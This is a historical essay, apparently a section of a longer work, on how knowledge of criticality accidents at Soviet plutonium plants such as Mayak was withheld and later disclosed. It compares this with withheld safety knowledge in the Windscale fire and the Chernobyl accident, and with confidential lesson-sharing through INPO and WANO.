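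The 60-litre vessel in the 1968 accident had an unfavourable geometry. Staff normally used it for very weak waste, and the rules prohibited the improvised transfer that put concentrated plutonium into it. Mayak's recorded remedy was to end the research that had brought organic solvents into the building. McLaughlin and colleagues mention no change to the vessel or to the pipework through which solvent could reach the waste tanks.

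### Why new vessels took so long

Vessel shape was the most important thing to change. Vargo concludes that favourable geometry could have prevented nine of the 14 Russian accidents on his list. Mayak had evidence of the danger from March 1953, but large-scale replacement of vessels began only after December 1965.

Wide vessels probably stayed in use mainly because of output. They hold a large batch in a small space, whereas it would take almost eight metres of the 127 mm pipe used at Y-12 to hold the contents of a 100-litre dissolver. Solids are also harder to stir and remove in a long pipe than in an open tank. Replacing a whole line of wide vessels meant redesigning gloveboxes, shielding and pipework, and possibly stopping production.

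Cost mattered too, at least at the beginning. The historian Kate Brown writes that Mayak's leaders saved money by cutting corners on training, facilities, worker safety and radiation monitoring while they rushed to make the first bomb cores. Her account fits the years when the plant acquired its wide vessels better than the 1960s, when the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal.

Design work explains only a small part of the delay. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, was already planning to replace its large plutonium vessels with pipes when a criticality accident in one of the vessels killed an operator in December 1958. It had expected the change to take six to eight months, but after the death it hurried the order and finished the installation before restarting about six weeks later. Tomsk-7, another Soviet plutonium complex, replaced nearly all the wide vessels in one of its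 facilities in nine months of 1964. Mayak may have had far more equipment to replace, which could explain the two to three years after 1965, but hardly the twelve years before.

Managers may also have believed that better discipline would be enough. After every accident except the one in 1957, investigators could point to someone who had broken a rule, and retraining that person was cheaper than rebuilding the line. American specialists made a similar judgement. About a month before the Los Alamos death, the laboratory's criticality committee reviewed the area and accepted its written controls for the months until the new pipes arrived, because those controls had worked for more than seven years.

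Mayak's managers, who could order new vessels, knew about the accidents in the old ones, so secrecy towards the outside world cannot explain why they failed to act on them. They set up the critical experiments with the accidents of 1953 and 1957 in mind, and senior managers came to the scene of the accidents in 1960 and 1962.

Secrecy inside the plant may have affected the operators more than secrecy towards outsiders. Under compartmentalisation, workers were told only what their own tasks required, so a warning from one building might never reach the next. Brown writes that security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints and procedures but kept them ignorant of how harmful the materials were. There is no record of whether the operator who stopped the mixing in 1965 had heard about the 1962 accident. Even an operator who knew about it would have seen little reason to worry,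 because the laboratory had mistakenly reported that the batch contained only 16 grams of uranium.

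## How the accidents were kept secret and how they became known

Before news of a criticality accident at Mayak could help anyone elsewhere, the shift had to tell its managers, Mayak had to tell the other Soviet plants, and somebody had to tell specialists abroad. News of the first accident almost stayed within the shift.

### What stayed inside the plant

According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the two operators who kept quiet in March 1953 expected no harm to their health. They may also have feared trouble, because the shift was breaking two rules at the time. Managers found out only because one of the operators fell ill. If his dose had been as low as his colleague's, he might never have asked for help, and Mayak might have no record of an accident in 1953.

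In two later accidents, staff deceived people who could have intervened. An engineer altered a log in 1960, and a shift supervisor tricked a radiation control supervisor in 1968. Neither was protecting a state secret. Nobody recorded their reasons, but they probably wanted to keep production going or correct a mistake before their superiors saw it.

Operators had little chance to learn from earlier accidents. In 1957 Mayak's general documents described the work of whole areas in broad terms, and the criticality rules appeared only on the instructions and data sheets at each glovebox. An operator could know one glovebox's 800-gram limit without knowing the reason for it, or that a vessel elsewhere on the site had gone critical four years earlier.

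The plant also threw away evidence. It kept the main shift logs for a year but the data sheets, which recorded the mass, time and temperature of each batch, for only one month. Mayak had changed its cleaning method two months before the April 1957 accident, so by the time of the accident it had probably discarded the sheets from the first weeks of the uranium buildup.

News of an accident moved up the hierarchy more easily once somebody was visibly ill or an alarm had sounded. In 1960 and 1962, senior managers reached the building while the vessel was still going critical. In December 1968, Mayak flew the two injured men to Moscow for treatment the day after the accident, so at least some doctors and officials there must have known about it.

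### What passed between Soviet plants

Process accidents happened at four Soviet nuclear sites: seven at Mayak, four at Tomsk-7, and one each at fuel plants in Electrostal, near Moscow, and Novosibirsk, in Siberia. McLaughlin and colleagues describe what investigators found after the Mayak accidents, but not who received the investigators' reports. How much the other plants knew therefore has to be inferred, and the evidence is mixed.

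The two big plutonium complexes, Mayak and Tomsk-7, shared some safety practices. The alarms at Mayak in 1960 and 1962 triggered at 110 milliroentgens an hour, as did those in the two Tomsk-7 buildings that had accidents in 1963. This suggests a common instruction or at least a common supplier. However, the alarms in Tomsk-7's uranium enrichment plant triggered at 7 milliroentgens an hour in 1961.

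There is less sign that the plants shared lessons about particular mistakes. In January 1963 a supervisor at Tomsk-7 recorded the uranium content of some waste as 18 grams per kilogram instead of 180. An operator later telephoned the laboratory for a result that should have exposed the error, but the laboratory read out the figure for a different vessel, and that figure, by coincidence, was also ten times too low. Staff then reused the solution to dissolve another uranium-rich batch, and about 2.5 kg of uranium ended up in one vessel, which went critical. Less than three years later, the laboratory at Mayak gave an operator the result for the wrong batch by telephone, which also led to a criticality accident.

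Solvent also contributed to accidents at both sites. At Tomsk-7, it was collecting in vessels that protected a vacuum system, where staff believed only water-based solutions would collect. The level gauges did not detect it because they worked by electrical contact and solvent conducts too poorly to trigger them. The solvent drew uranium out of the water beneath it until one vessel held about 65 litres of solvent with 2.14 kg of uranium, and in December 1963 it went critical. At Mayak, solvent that had collected unnoticed in a tank meant for weak water-based waste led to the accident of 1968.

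If warnings from Tomsk-7 reached Mayak, they had no visible effect. This is weak evidence that they never arrived, because Mayak did not always act on lessons it already had. It overloaded a dissolver in 1965 after having a similar accident in 1962.

By the 1990s, one organisation, the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, had information on all four sites. Its criticality specialists had regulatory oversight of the plants. Vladimir Frolov, the specialist whose lecture Vargo wrote up, worked there. Neither account records when the institute received its information. Reports most likely reached Moscow and Obninsk fairly reliably, but other plants much less so.

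### What the public heard: the explosion of September 1957

The clearest example of what the Soviet authorities told the public comes from a different kind of accident. *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) describes the explosion of an underground waste tank at Mayak on 29 September 1957, five months after the uranium accident.

The tank held 70 to 80 tonnes of highly radioactive liquid waste, which heated itself as it decayed and so needed constant cooling. The cooling system failed, and Mayak left it unrepaired for a long time. The waste reached about 350°C and the water evaporated, leaving a dry mixture of ammonium nitrate and acetates. The mixture exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT and blew off a concrete lid weighing about 160 tonnes.

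The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity (one curie is 37 billion decays per second). About 90 per cent of it settled near the site, and the rest drifted 300 to 350 km north-east. Later surveys found measurable contamination over 23,000 square km, where about 270,000 people lived. In the first hours, cars, buses and workers' shoes carried radioactive material into the closed town, and the residents did not immediately notice.

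The authorities reacted quickly in some respects, approving an emergency programme by 2 October that included evacuation and checks on food. They moved 1,100 people out of the three nearest settlements within one to two weeks, and more than 10,000 people from 22 settlements over nearly two years. They set limits on strontium-90 in food, which Naseer calls the first of their kind. But they did not tell the evacuees why they had to leave.

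This silence made the protective measures less effective. In early 1958 the authorities closed off about 700 square kilometres and assigned police to guard it. People went on using some of this land, partly because they lacked clean pastures and hayfields and partly because nobody had officially told them about the contamination.

Vague reports of a catastrophe reached the Western press in 1958. The first detailed account came in 1979, when the dissident Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev published *The Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*. He worked largely from Soviet papers about wildlife in contaminated lakes and forests, which omitted the cause of the contamination. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989, almost 32 years after it happened. The closed town was not on maps, so the disaster took its name from Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map.

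Files the CIA released in the late 1970s show that it knew something of the accident long before Medvedev's book. Critics of nuclear power argued that the agency had kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. An intelligence agency would have wanted to protect its informants in any case.

The Soviet Union withheld an official account of this explosion for three decades, and criticality accidents were easier to hide. The explosion forced villages to be evacuated and killed trees, whereas a criticality accident took place in one room and usually left the equipment intact. Of the 22 process accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues list, only one caused measurable contamination with fission products beyond the plant boundary, at levels slightly above natural. Outsiders had almost nothing to detect, so they depended on someone telling them.

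### What specialists abroad could learn

American specialists began publishing reviews of criticality accidents in 1960. The first appeared in a commercial series on nuclear energy and the second in the proceedings of a 1961 symposium in Karlsruhe, so a Soviet institute could have obtained either. The first edition of *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton, 1967) described 34 accidents, six of them in production plants. Stratton worked at Los Alamos, and some of the accidents he described happened at plants that made material for American weapons.

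Hugh Paxton, who worked on critical experiments at Los Alamos in its early decades, writes in a foreword to McLaughlin and colleagues' edition that staff circulated accounts of accidents to discourage others from repeating them. Publishing the details of the laboratory's fatal process accident in December 1958 also revealed causes that were not obvious.

That accident could have interested Mayak's staff. Stratton describes a wide tank in which a layer of solvent about 20 cm thick, holding 3.27 kg of plutonium, lay on top of a water-based solution and was not quite deep enough to go critical. When the operator switched on a stirrer, the liquid rose along the walls, the solvent layer thickened in the middle, and the tank went critical. This account was in print more than a year before a Mayak operator poured plutonium-rich solvent into a 60-litre vessel in December 1968. Nobody has recorded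 whether Mayak's staff had read it, and reading it might not have stopped them.

Almost no information about Soviet accidents reached the West. Stratton's only Soviet entry is dated "1953 or 1954" and reports that two people close to a reactor received 300 and 450 roentgens, or roughly the same number of rad. Stratton did not know the location, facility or cause, and could only guess that somebody had stacked too much material in a small experimental assembly. Engineers could learn nothing from the entry. The doses do not match the 1,000 and 100 rad of the Mayak accident in March 1953, so the entry probably describes a different event.

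Stratton and Smith (1989) repeated the entry almost word for word in the second edition, 22 years later. They added an appendix on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident but no Soviet process accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues dropped the entry in 2000, when they could replace it with 19 Russian accidents, with dates and places.

Two accidents in December 1965 show most clearly the difference in disclosure lag, the time between an accident and the date on which others who could learn from it are told. On 16 December a dissolver went critical at Mayak. Two weeks later, at Mol in Belgium, a technician removed one control rod from an experimental reactor before, rather than after, inserting another, and lost his left foot as a result of the radiation dose. Stratton included the Belgian accident in the edition that Los Alamos distributed in September 1967, a lag of 21 months. American specialists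 first heard a systematic account of the Mayak accident in August 1997, after almost 32 years.

The Belgian reactor was a research machine, but American weapons plants also published accounts of their accidents, including the masses, volumes and vessel shapes. Secrecy was therefore a Soviet choice, since making plutonium for bombs did not require it. The Soviet Union may have judged that such details would reveal too much about its output.

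### What was missing from the Western picture

The missing accidents distorted what Western specialists believed. Comparing the 1989 edition with the list in McLaughlin and colleagues, up to the same date, shows how much:

| Process accidents up to March 1989 | Listed in 1989 | Known in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 20 |
| Before June 1958 | 0 | 3 |
| June 1958 to July 1964 | 6 | 11 |
| After July 1964 | 2 | 6 |
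| Involving plutonium | 3 | 8 |
| Involving solid metal | 0 | 1 |
| Deaths | 2 | 7 |

The Western list of process accidents began with the June 1958 accident at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. By then, Mayak had already had three, which had killed four people.

Stratton and Smith wrote that the most obvious characteristic of plant accidents was that all of them involved solutions. They suggested that safety work might well concentrate on solutions, though they added that this did not justify neglecting other materials. They did not know about an accident at Tomsk-7 in December 1978 that involved plutonium metal. Vargo describes a storage box designed for one ingot but large enough to hold several. An operator had put in three and was adding a fourth when the box went critical and the burst threw the fourth ingot out. The operator received up to 250 rad to the whole body and up to 2,000 rad to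 the hands, and then removed the other ingots by hand.

Their advice has held up reasonably well, since the Tomsk-7 accident is the only one on the 2000 list that involved metal rather than a solution or slurry. But a plant manager who read the 1989 edition would have thought that no process accident had ever involved metal.

They also observed that accidents had become about ten times rarer since July 1964, and credited this to dedication to fundamental safety principles. With the Soviet accidents included, the drop is smaller but still sevenfold, from about 1.8 accidents a year to about one every four years.

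### The disclosure of the 1990s

The end of the Soviet Union brought Los Alamos scientists into contact with their Russian counterparts. By 1994 they were working on criticality safety with four Russian sites: the institute at Obninsk, the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, and the two weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk). McLaughlin and colleagues' project took nearly eight years from the first vague idea to the finished report.

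Two new accidents sped up part of the disclosure. In late 1996 the US Department of Energy planned a criticality safety course for Russia's nuclear regulator, to be held in August 1997. In May 1997 uranium that had been settling for years in two tanks at the Novosibirsk fuel plant went critical several times. A month later, a researcher at Arzamas-16 received a fatal dose while assembling an experiment by hand. After hearing of these accidents, the American organisers asked their hosts about earlier ones, and the hosts arranged for Frolov to speak.

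Staff from the regulator and the atomic ministry joined the discussion, which became so quick and lively that Vargo could not attribute every detail to a speaker. He published his account in April 1999.

The Russians were more willing to talk about old accidents than recent ones. They were reluctant to discuss the death at Arzamas-16, which had happened two months before, so Vargo relied on news reports for his account of it. He took their reluctance as a sign that the experiment might have involved real weapon components. Less than three years later, McLaughlin and colleagues published diagrams of that experiment, including the arrangement of the parts.

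Vargo also suspected that he had not heard about every accident. Stratton had listed 21 American accidents in experimental assemblies from 1946 to 1966, while Frolov's history listed only one for all of Russia. McLaughlin and colleagues proved him right, adding five more Russian accidents of this kind at the two weapons laboratories and the Kurchatov Institute, the earliest from April 1953.

McLaughlin and colleagues worked from the original Russian notes, but they also needed people who could explain them. Some of the Russians answered questions by telephone from home late at night, to match working hours at Los Alamos. Others spent evenings at an American author's house after a full day of meetings. Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak answered questions on one such evening and returned two days later for another four hours. His only payment was a meal each time. McLaughlin and colleagues say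 he wanted to help produce an accurate and complete account of all seven Mayak accidents.

The account depended heavily on a few willing people and could easily have been less complete. Some information had probably already been lost. McLaughlin and colleagues note that the records of process accidents in general show what operators did but seldom what they were thinking. This limits learning, because it is hard to train people out of a mistake without knowing why it seemed reasonable to them.

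McLaughlin and colleagues planned a Russian edition as well as an English one. For many Russian plant workers it would have been the first chance to read about accidents in their own industry.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The accounts by Vargo and by McLaughlin and colleagues differ on many points, although they were published 13 months apart and shared a main informant. Fission counts are in units of 10¹⁷.

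| Accident | Point at issue | Vargo | McLaughlin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, March 1953 | Fate of the worst-exposed operator | Should have died within a week | Died 35 years later |
| Mayak, March 1953 | Fissions | 2.5 | 2 |
| Mayak, April 1957 | Fissions | 2 | 1 |
| Mayak, January 1958 | Fissions | 2.3 | 2 |
| Mayak, December 1960 | Fissions | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tomsk-7, 1961 | Date | 14 August | 14 July |
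| Tomsk-7, December 1963 | Date | 13 December | 2 December |
| Electrostal, 1965 | Date | 13 November | 3 November |
| Mayak, December 1965 | Uranium limit for the dissolver | 2 kg | 0.3 kg |
| Mayak, December 1965 | What ended the reaction | Cadmium solution | Cadmium foil |
| Mayak, December 1965 | Fissions | 7 | 5.5 |
| Mayak, December 1968 | Fissions in the first burst | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mayak, December 1968 | Fissions in the burst that killed the supervisor | 0.05 | 1 |

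The dates look like note-taking mistakes. McLaughlin and colleagues are more likely to be right, because their day-by-day or hour-by-hour accounts fit the dates they give.

Most of the differences between the reported fission counts are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. For the Electrostal accident, two methods gave results a factor of two apart. The figures for the last burst in 1968, however, differ by a factor of 20. McLaughlin and colleagues derived theirs from the doses and from radiation measurements made an hour later, and Vargo does not explain his. It is also hard to see how a burst half the size of the first could have given the supervisor more than three times the dose of the operator who was pouring the solvent, unless the supervisor was much closer to it.

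The most important uncertainty is the uranium limit in 1965, because the lesson of the accident depends on it. The dissolver held 2.2 kg of uranium. If the limit was 2 kg, staff exceeded it by only a tenth, and the main fault was that the limit left no safety margin. If it was 0.3 kg, the limit was sound and the fault was a laboratory result that understated the batch's uranium content.

The lower figure is far more plausible. At 90 per cent enrichment, 2 kg of uranium contains 1.8 kg of uranium-235, more than twice the minimum that can go critical in water. Mayak's known limits in 1957 and 1960 were below that minimum. The dissolver was also meant for residues that usually contained less than 1 per cent uranium, so a 2 kg limit would have made little sense.

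The accounts disagree about cadmium because Vargo's notes seem to have merged two attempts to add it. Staff first added the cadmium solution to the wrong vessel, and a later attempt worked.

Specialists outside Russia have few ways to check either account. McLaughlin and colleagues state that their descriptions contain all the information effectively available. But 23 years later, a medical study by Азизова and colleagues corrected the dates of death and the doses for the January 1958 accident, which suggests that Russian archives may hold more.

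### The gap in American standards

Even after publication, the lessons did not always reach the people who wrote the rules. In 1998 the US Department of Energy issued a standard for plutonium facilities that still counted only two of the eight accidents that had by then occurred in plutonium processing, those at Los Alamos in 1958 and at Hanford in Washington state in 1962.

Soviet secrecy explains five of the six omissions: the Mayak accidents of 1953, 1960, 1962 and 1968, and the one with metal ingots at Tomsk-7. The sixth omitted accident happened in August 1970 at Windscale in Britain, where about 39 litres of solvent had been trapped in a vessel for months and had collected 2.15 kg of plutonium. This accident was not secret, and Stratton and Smith had described it in a 1989 report that the Department of Energy itself published. But the standard relied on Stratton's 1967 edition, which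 came out before the accident.

The department could have learned even about the Soviet accidents, because it had paid for the course at which Frolov spoke in August 1997, the year before it issued the standard. But one office ran the programme of cooperation with Russia, and Vargo's report would not be published for another year, so the people who compiled the standard may well not have known about the lecture. Staff at an American plant who relied on the standard's count in 1998 would not have known that plutonium solutions at Mayak had killed one man and caused two others to lose their legs.

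## Withheld knowledge in the Windscale fire and the Chernobyl accident

The Mayak records seldom show who received a warning, so it is hard to tell whether operators would have acted differently if they had known more. Two reactor accidents are better documented. In October 1957 a British plutonium reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. American scientists had known about the hazard since the Second World War, but an American law restricted what they could tell the British. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Its emergency shutdown probably triggered the explosion because of a fault that the designers had described in a letter to the plant's director two years earlier.

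### Windscale: energy stored in graphite

Britain built the two Windscale reactors, known as piles, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Each was a huge stack of graphite, which slows neutrons as water does, with uranium fuel in channels through it. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, air flowed through each pile at more than 20 miles an hour to remove 100 megawatts of heat.

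Fast neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place. The displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy after Eugene Wigner, who foresaw the damage while working on the American bomb project. In cool graphite the atoms may stay displaced for years, but when the graphite warms up, they slip back into place and release the energy as heat.

The danger depends on how much energy each degree of warming releases. If S is the energy stored per gram, T the temperature and c the heat needed to warm a gram by one degree (roughly one joule), the graphite starts to heat itself when

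−dS/dT > c

From then on the temperature rises on its own until the stored energy runs low or the cooling air removes heat faster than the graphite releases it. The Windscale piles were prone to this because the air kept much of their graphite cool enough for the energy to build up.

In 1952 one of the piles heated up unexpectedly while it was shut down. After that, staff released the stored energy deliberately from time to time, by running the reactor with little cooling until the graphite began to heat itself. They had done this eight times in pile 1 before they started another release on 7 October 1957. Ragheb (2017), in *Windscale Accident*, calls the operation routine maintenance, but the staff had no proper manual for it. The thermometers were also in the wrong places for it, because engineers had positioned them for normal running.

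On 8 October the release seemed to be dying out, so the staff heated the pile a second time. Two days later they found fuel burning. They tried carbon dioxide without success, then put the fire out with water on 11 October. EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* describes the fire as the first reactor accident to release substantial radiation beyond a plant's boundaries. Officials confiscated milk from nearby farms because it contained radioactive iodine.

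### How much the McMahon Act mattered

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, barred officials from giving other countries, including wartime allies, information about producing fissile material. Many British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the Americans had kept almost all of them away from the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Britain therefore designed its piles knowing little about how graphite behaves after long irradiation. An agreement in 1948 reopened some technical exchange, and American visitors apparently raised the problem of stored energy that year, after construction had begun.

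The Act probably did the most harm at the design stage. With American data in 1946, the British might have chosen a reactor whose graphite ran hotter and so stored less energy. They could hardly rebuild the piles afterwards.

Withheld knowledge explains much less about the week of the fire. By then the staff had known about the hazard for five years from their own reactors. Their mistakes came from poor instructions and badly placed instruments, and they could not have learned from any American report which channels in their own pile would get hottest.

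*Windscale 1957* (Arnold, 1992), the standard history, treats the lack of American help as one of several handicaps in a project short of time, staff and research. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the book's foreword, in which the metallurgist Sir Alan Cottrell likens the accident to a wartime battle, full of "misjudgements, professional rivalries, brilliant improvisation, desperate decisions". This description does not fit easily with the idea that one missing fact caused the fire.

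The Act may have had more influence on what happened after the fire. A British inquiry reported within weeks, but the government published only a summary, and the full report did not come out until 1988. According to Wikipedia's *Windscale fire*, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared that the incident would harm nuclear relations with the United States. He was trying to get the McMahon Act relaxed, and Congress amended it in 1958. Some of the lesson still reached the United States. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) names the fire as an inspiration for later American risk studies.

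### The Leningrad accident of 1975

Most of the evidence on Chernobyl comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, written by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission that checked the reactor's design against the rules in force when the plant was built.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type with a graphite core seven metres high and almost twelve across, cooled by boiling water. Because the graphite does the moderating, the water affects the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so k rises when more of the water boils. Bubbles had stopped the excursions in the Mayak tanks, but in an RBMK with well-used fuel they could make an excursion worse.

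The designers had calculated that if the core lost all its water, the reactor would eventually shut itself down. Later calculations, beginning in 1980, showed that this loss would instead raise k by about five times the difference between critical and prompt critical.

The first RBMK started up in 1973 near Leningrad. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the accident there mostly from memoirs. On the night before 30 November 1975 the crew was taking one of two turbines out of service for repair. An engineer disconnected the wrong generator, and the protection system stopped the reactor.

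The crew then restarted the reactor, which is hard to do safely soon after a shutdown. Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up for hours after the power falls. To compensate, operators must pull control rods out of the core. The more they pull out, the harder it is to keep the power even across the core, and part of a large core can overheat while the rest seems normal. At Leningrad, a fuel channel burst and released radioactivity.

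Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. A government commission set up in 1976 evidently thought there were other causes, since it discussed the need for a faster emergency shutdown system. The Soviet commission of 1991 concluded that the 1976 group had understood the role of the reactor's design, but that those in charge of other RBMKs never learned the real causes.

Part of the reason was probably that the plants belonged to different ministries. Leningrad came under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the weapons ministry that also ran Mayak, and Chernobyl came under the Ministry of Power. The state body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the weapons ministry until 1984.

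Yusov and colleagues mention that Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at the Leningrad plant when the accident happened, though he did not see it. Even so, the IAEA found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, and blamed this on poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants.

Chernobyl did receive a rule that operators had to keep a minimum "operating reactivity margin", a measure of how much the rods still in the core reduce k, counted in standard rods. Below 26 rods they needed the chief engineer's permission to keep running, and below 15 they had to shut down. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that this rule followed the Leningrad accident and that staff understood it as a way to keep the power even across the core. Dyatlov had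 a personal interest in saying so, because a Soviet court had jailed him for the Chernobyl accident. But the Soviet commission also found that the operating procedures treated the margin in this way and did not indicate that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

### The control-rod effect of 1983

An RBMK control rod had a neutron-absorbing upper part with a 4.5-metre graphite section hanging below it. While the absorber was withdrawn, the graphite displaced water that would otherwise have absorbed neutrons. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with about 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, which raised reactivity there. At 0.4 metres a second, the rod took about three seconds to push out this water.

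Start-up teams measured the effect in late 1983 at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's unit 4. Y. M. Cherkashov, deputy head of the institute that had designed the reactor, described it in a letter on 2 February 1984. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation with an introduction that credits the letter to Ignalina's operators, but Cherkashov signed it.

The mailing list included officials in Moscow, the heads of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants, and the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's science. A recipient near Leningrad was probably the head of the plant there. Several addresses were only post-box numbers, the usual Soviet way of concealing nuclear and military organisations. But the plant directors heard quickly, within about three months.

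The letter was not alarming. Lowering 24 emergency rods had at first raised k by only 3 per cent of the step to prompt critical. Cherkashov called the effect a known phenomenon and noted that it had not appeared when all the rods dropped together, because some were already partly inserted. He proposed design changes and, until they were made, a limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods, with the rest inserted at least half a metre into the core. The Soviet commission later pointed out that this limit alone would have allowed the margin to fall to between three and five rods.

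The Kurchatov Institute was more worried and warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop in power might raise k, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The IAEA reports a widespread view that the necessary conditions would never occur. Neither the rods nor the operating procedures changed before the accident.

Knowledge about the reactor's faults was therefore spread unevenly by April 1986:

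| What was known | Who knew | What the operators had |
|---|---|---|
| The design had contributed to the 1975 accident | Investigators, the design institute, the Kurchatov Institute | A minimum margin, without its full purpose |
| Steam raised k more strongly when fewer rods were in the core | The design institute, from a 1980 study | No warning |
| Rods could raise k at the start of a shutdown | The designers, the Kurchatov Institute, Moscow officials, plant directors | No warning |

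The security services also had information about weaknesses in the design of Soviet nuclear plants and their possible consequences, which Samoilov (1983) discussed in a KGB report from Moscow, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*.

### Whether the operators could have used it

On 25 April 1986 the crew of unit 4 was lowering the power for a test of whether a slowing turbine could still drive the cooling pumps. The grid controller asked for a delay, so the reactor ran at half power for about eleven hours. Soon after midnight the power dropped almost to zero. The crew withdrew nearly all the rods to overcome the xenon, and settled for 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700.

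By 01:22:30 the margin was eight rods, though investigators calculated this only after the accident. Post-accident studies found that an emergency shutdown with a margin of 30 rods cut reactivity sharply. With 15 rods it did little for the first six seconds, and with seven it raised reactivity for the first eight seconds. An operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, for reasons nobody has established. Three seconds later the instruments signalled that the power was rising too fast.

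Knowing about the fault would probably have helped the crew only if they had acted on it early. The Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30 the emergency system could no longer stop the reactor without damaging the core. A crew that understood this might have abandoned the test when the power collapsed, instead of pulling out more rods. But the operators had already run the reactor with its reactivity margin below the 15-rod limit for more than six hours the previous day. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The IAEA still criticised the crew, above all for changing the test procedure on the spot.

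Secrecy between ministries explains fairly well why the Leningrad findings did not reach Chernobyl. It explains less of what happened after 1983, because by then the plant's director was on the mailing list and the start-up team at unit 4 had seen the effect for itself. But nobody turned this information into an instruction or told the operators why it mattered.

Soviet officials also withheld what they knew about the control rods from the rest of the world after the accident. In August 1986 their experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the cause was an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff, and said nothing about the rods. The IAEA's advisers accepted this in their first report. Some foreign analysts then found that steam alone could hardly account for the speed of the power surge, and proposed the rods as an additional cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect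 in 1987.

In 1992 the IAEA's advisers moved much of the blame from the operators to the design. They withdrew some of the original charges, including that the operators had broken a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts. They called it reprehensible that people had known of the control rod fault for so long without fixing it, and listed poor exchange of safety information among the causes of the accident.

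### INPO: sharing lessons in confidence

Safety information can also fail to reach operators when there is no state secrecy. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was not damaged because it was at low power. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor, urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had a reactor from the same maker, also cut back the cooling water after a valve stuck open. About half of that reactor's core melted.

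American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every utility with a nuclear power plant belongs to it and reports equipment failures and unusual events. INPO's staff pick out the important ones and tell all members what to do about them. Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and check whether it has acted on these recommendations. INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5.

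The plant's owner receives the detailed evaluation, and the government regulator may consult it, but the public may not. Managers are more likely to admit mistakes if journalists and opposing lawyers cannot read the admission. In the early years, utilities also had little to lose by helping one another, because most were regional monopolies.

INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that its power came from the industry's shared fear of another accident, which would hurt every company. Chief executives learned at an annual meeting how their plants compared with others. The industry's mutual insurer also considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

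Rees's most striking example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The regulator shut it down in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been pressing the owner for years to improve. Early in 1988 it sent the company a scathing assessment of its top management, and the chief executive soon left.

American plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990, and none of the reactors has had a core melt since 1979. INPO cannot take all the credit, because the regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities had financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. The most direct evidence of INPO's influence comes from a few cases, such as Peach Bottom, where it is clear whom INPO pressed and what they did.

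Critics object that the public bears the risk but cannot read the reports. In 1984 the campaign group Critical Mass asked the regulator to release INPO reports on safety events. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The ruling protects candour, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is strict enough.

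INPO's oversight is sometimes not strict enough. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visits nor the regulator's inspections had caught it.

### WANO and its weaker pressure

Chernobyl led operators to extend the idea to other countries. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, and it includes both Soviet-designed and Western plants. Operators report events to regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and WANO circulates the lessons among its members. Teams from other countries also review plants, and the detailed findings go to the plant's operator, not to the public.

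WANO has had less leverage over its members than INPO has had over its own. WANO's members answer to different governments, and no common insurer ties their premiums to its findings. Unplanned shutdowns worldwide fell by more than half during the 1990s, but safer equipment and national regulators also contributed. In 2003 WANO's chairman, Hajimu Maeda, warned members about complacency, which he said began with a loss of motivation to learn from others. Members did not agree to a review of every plant at least once every four years until after the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

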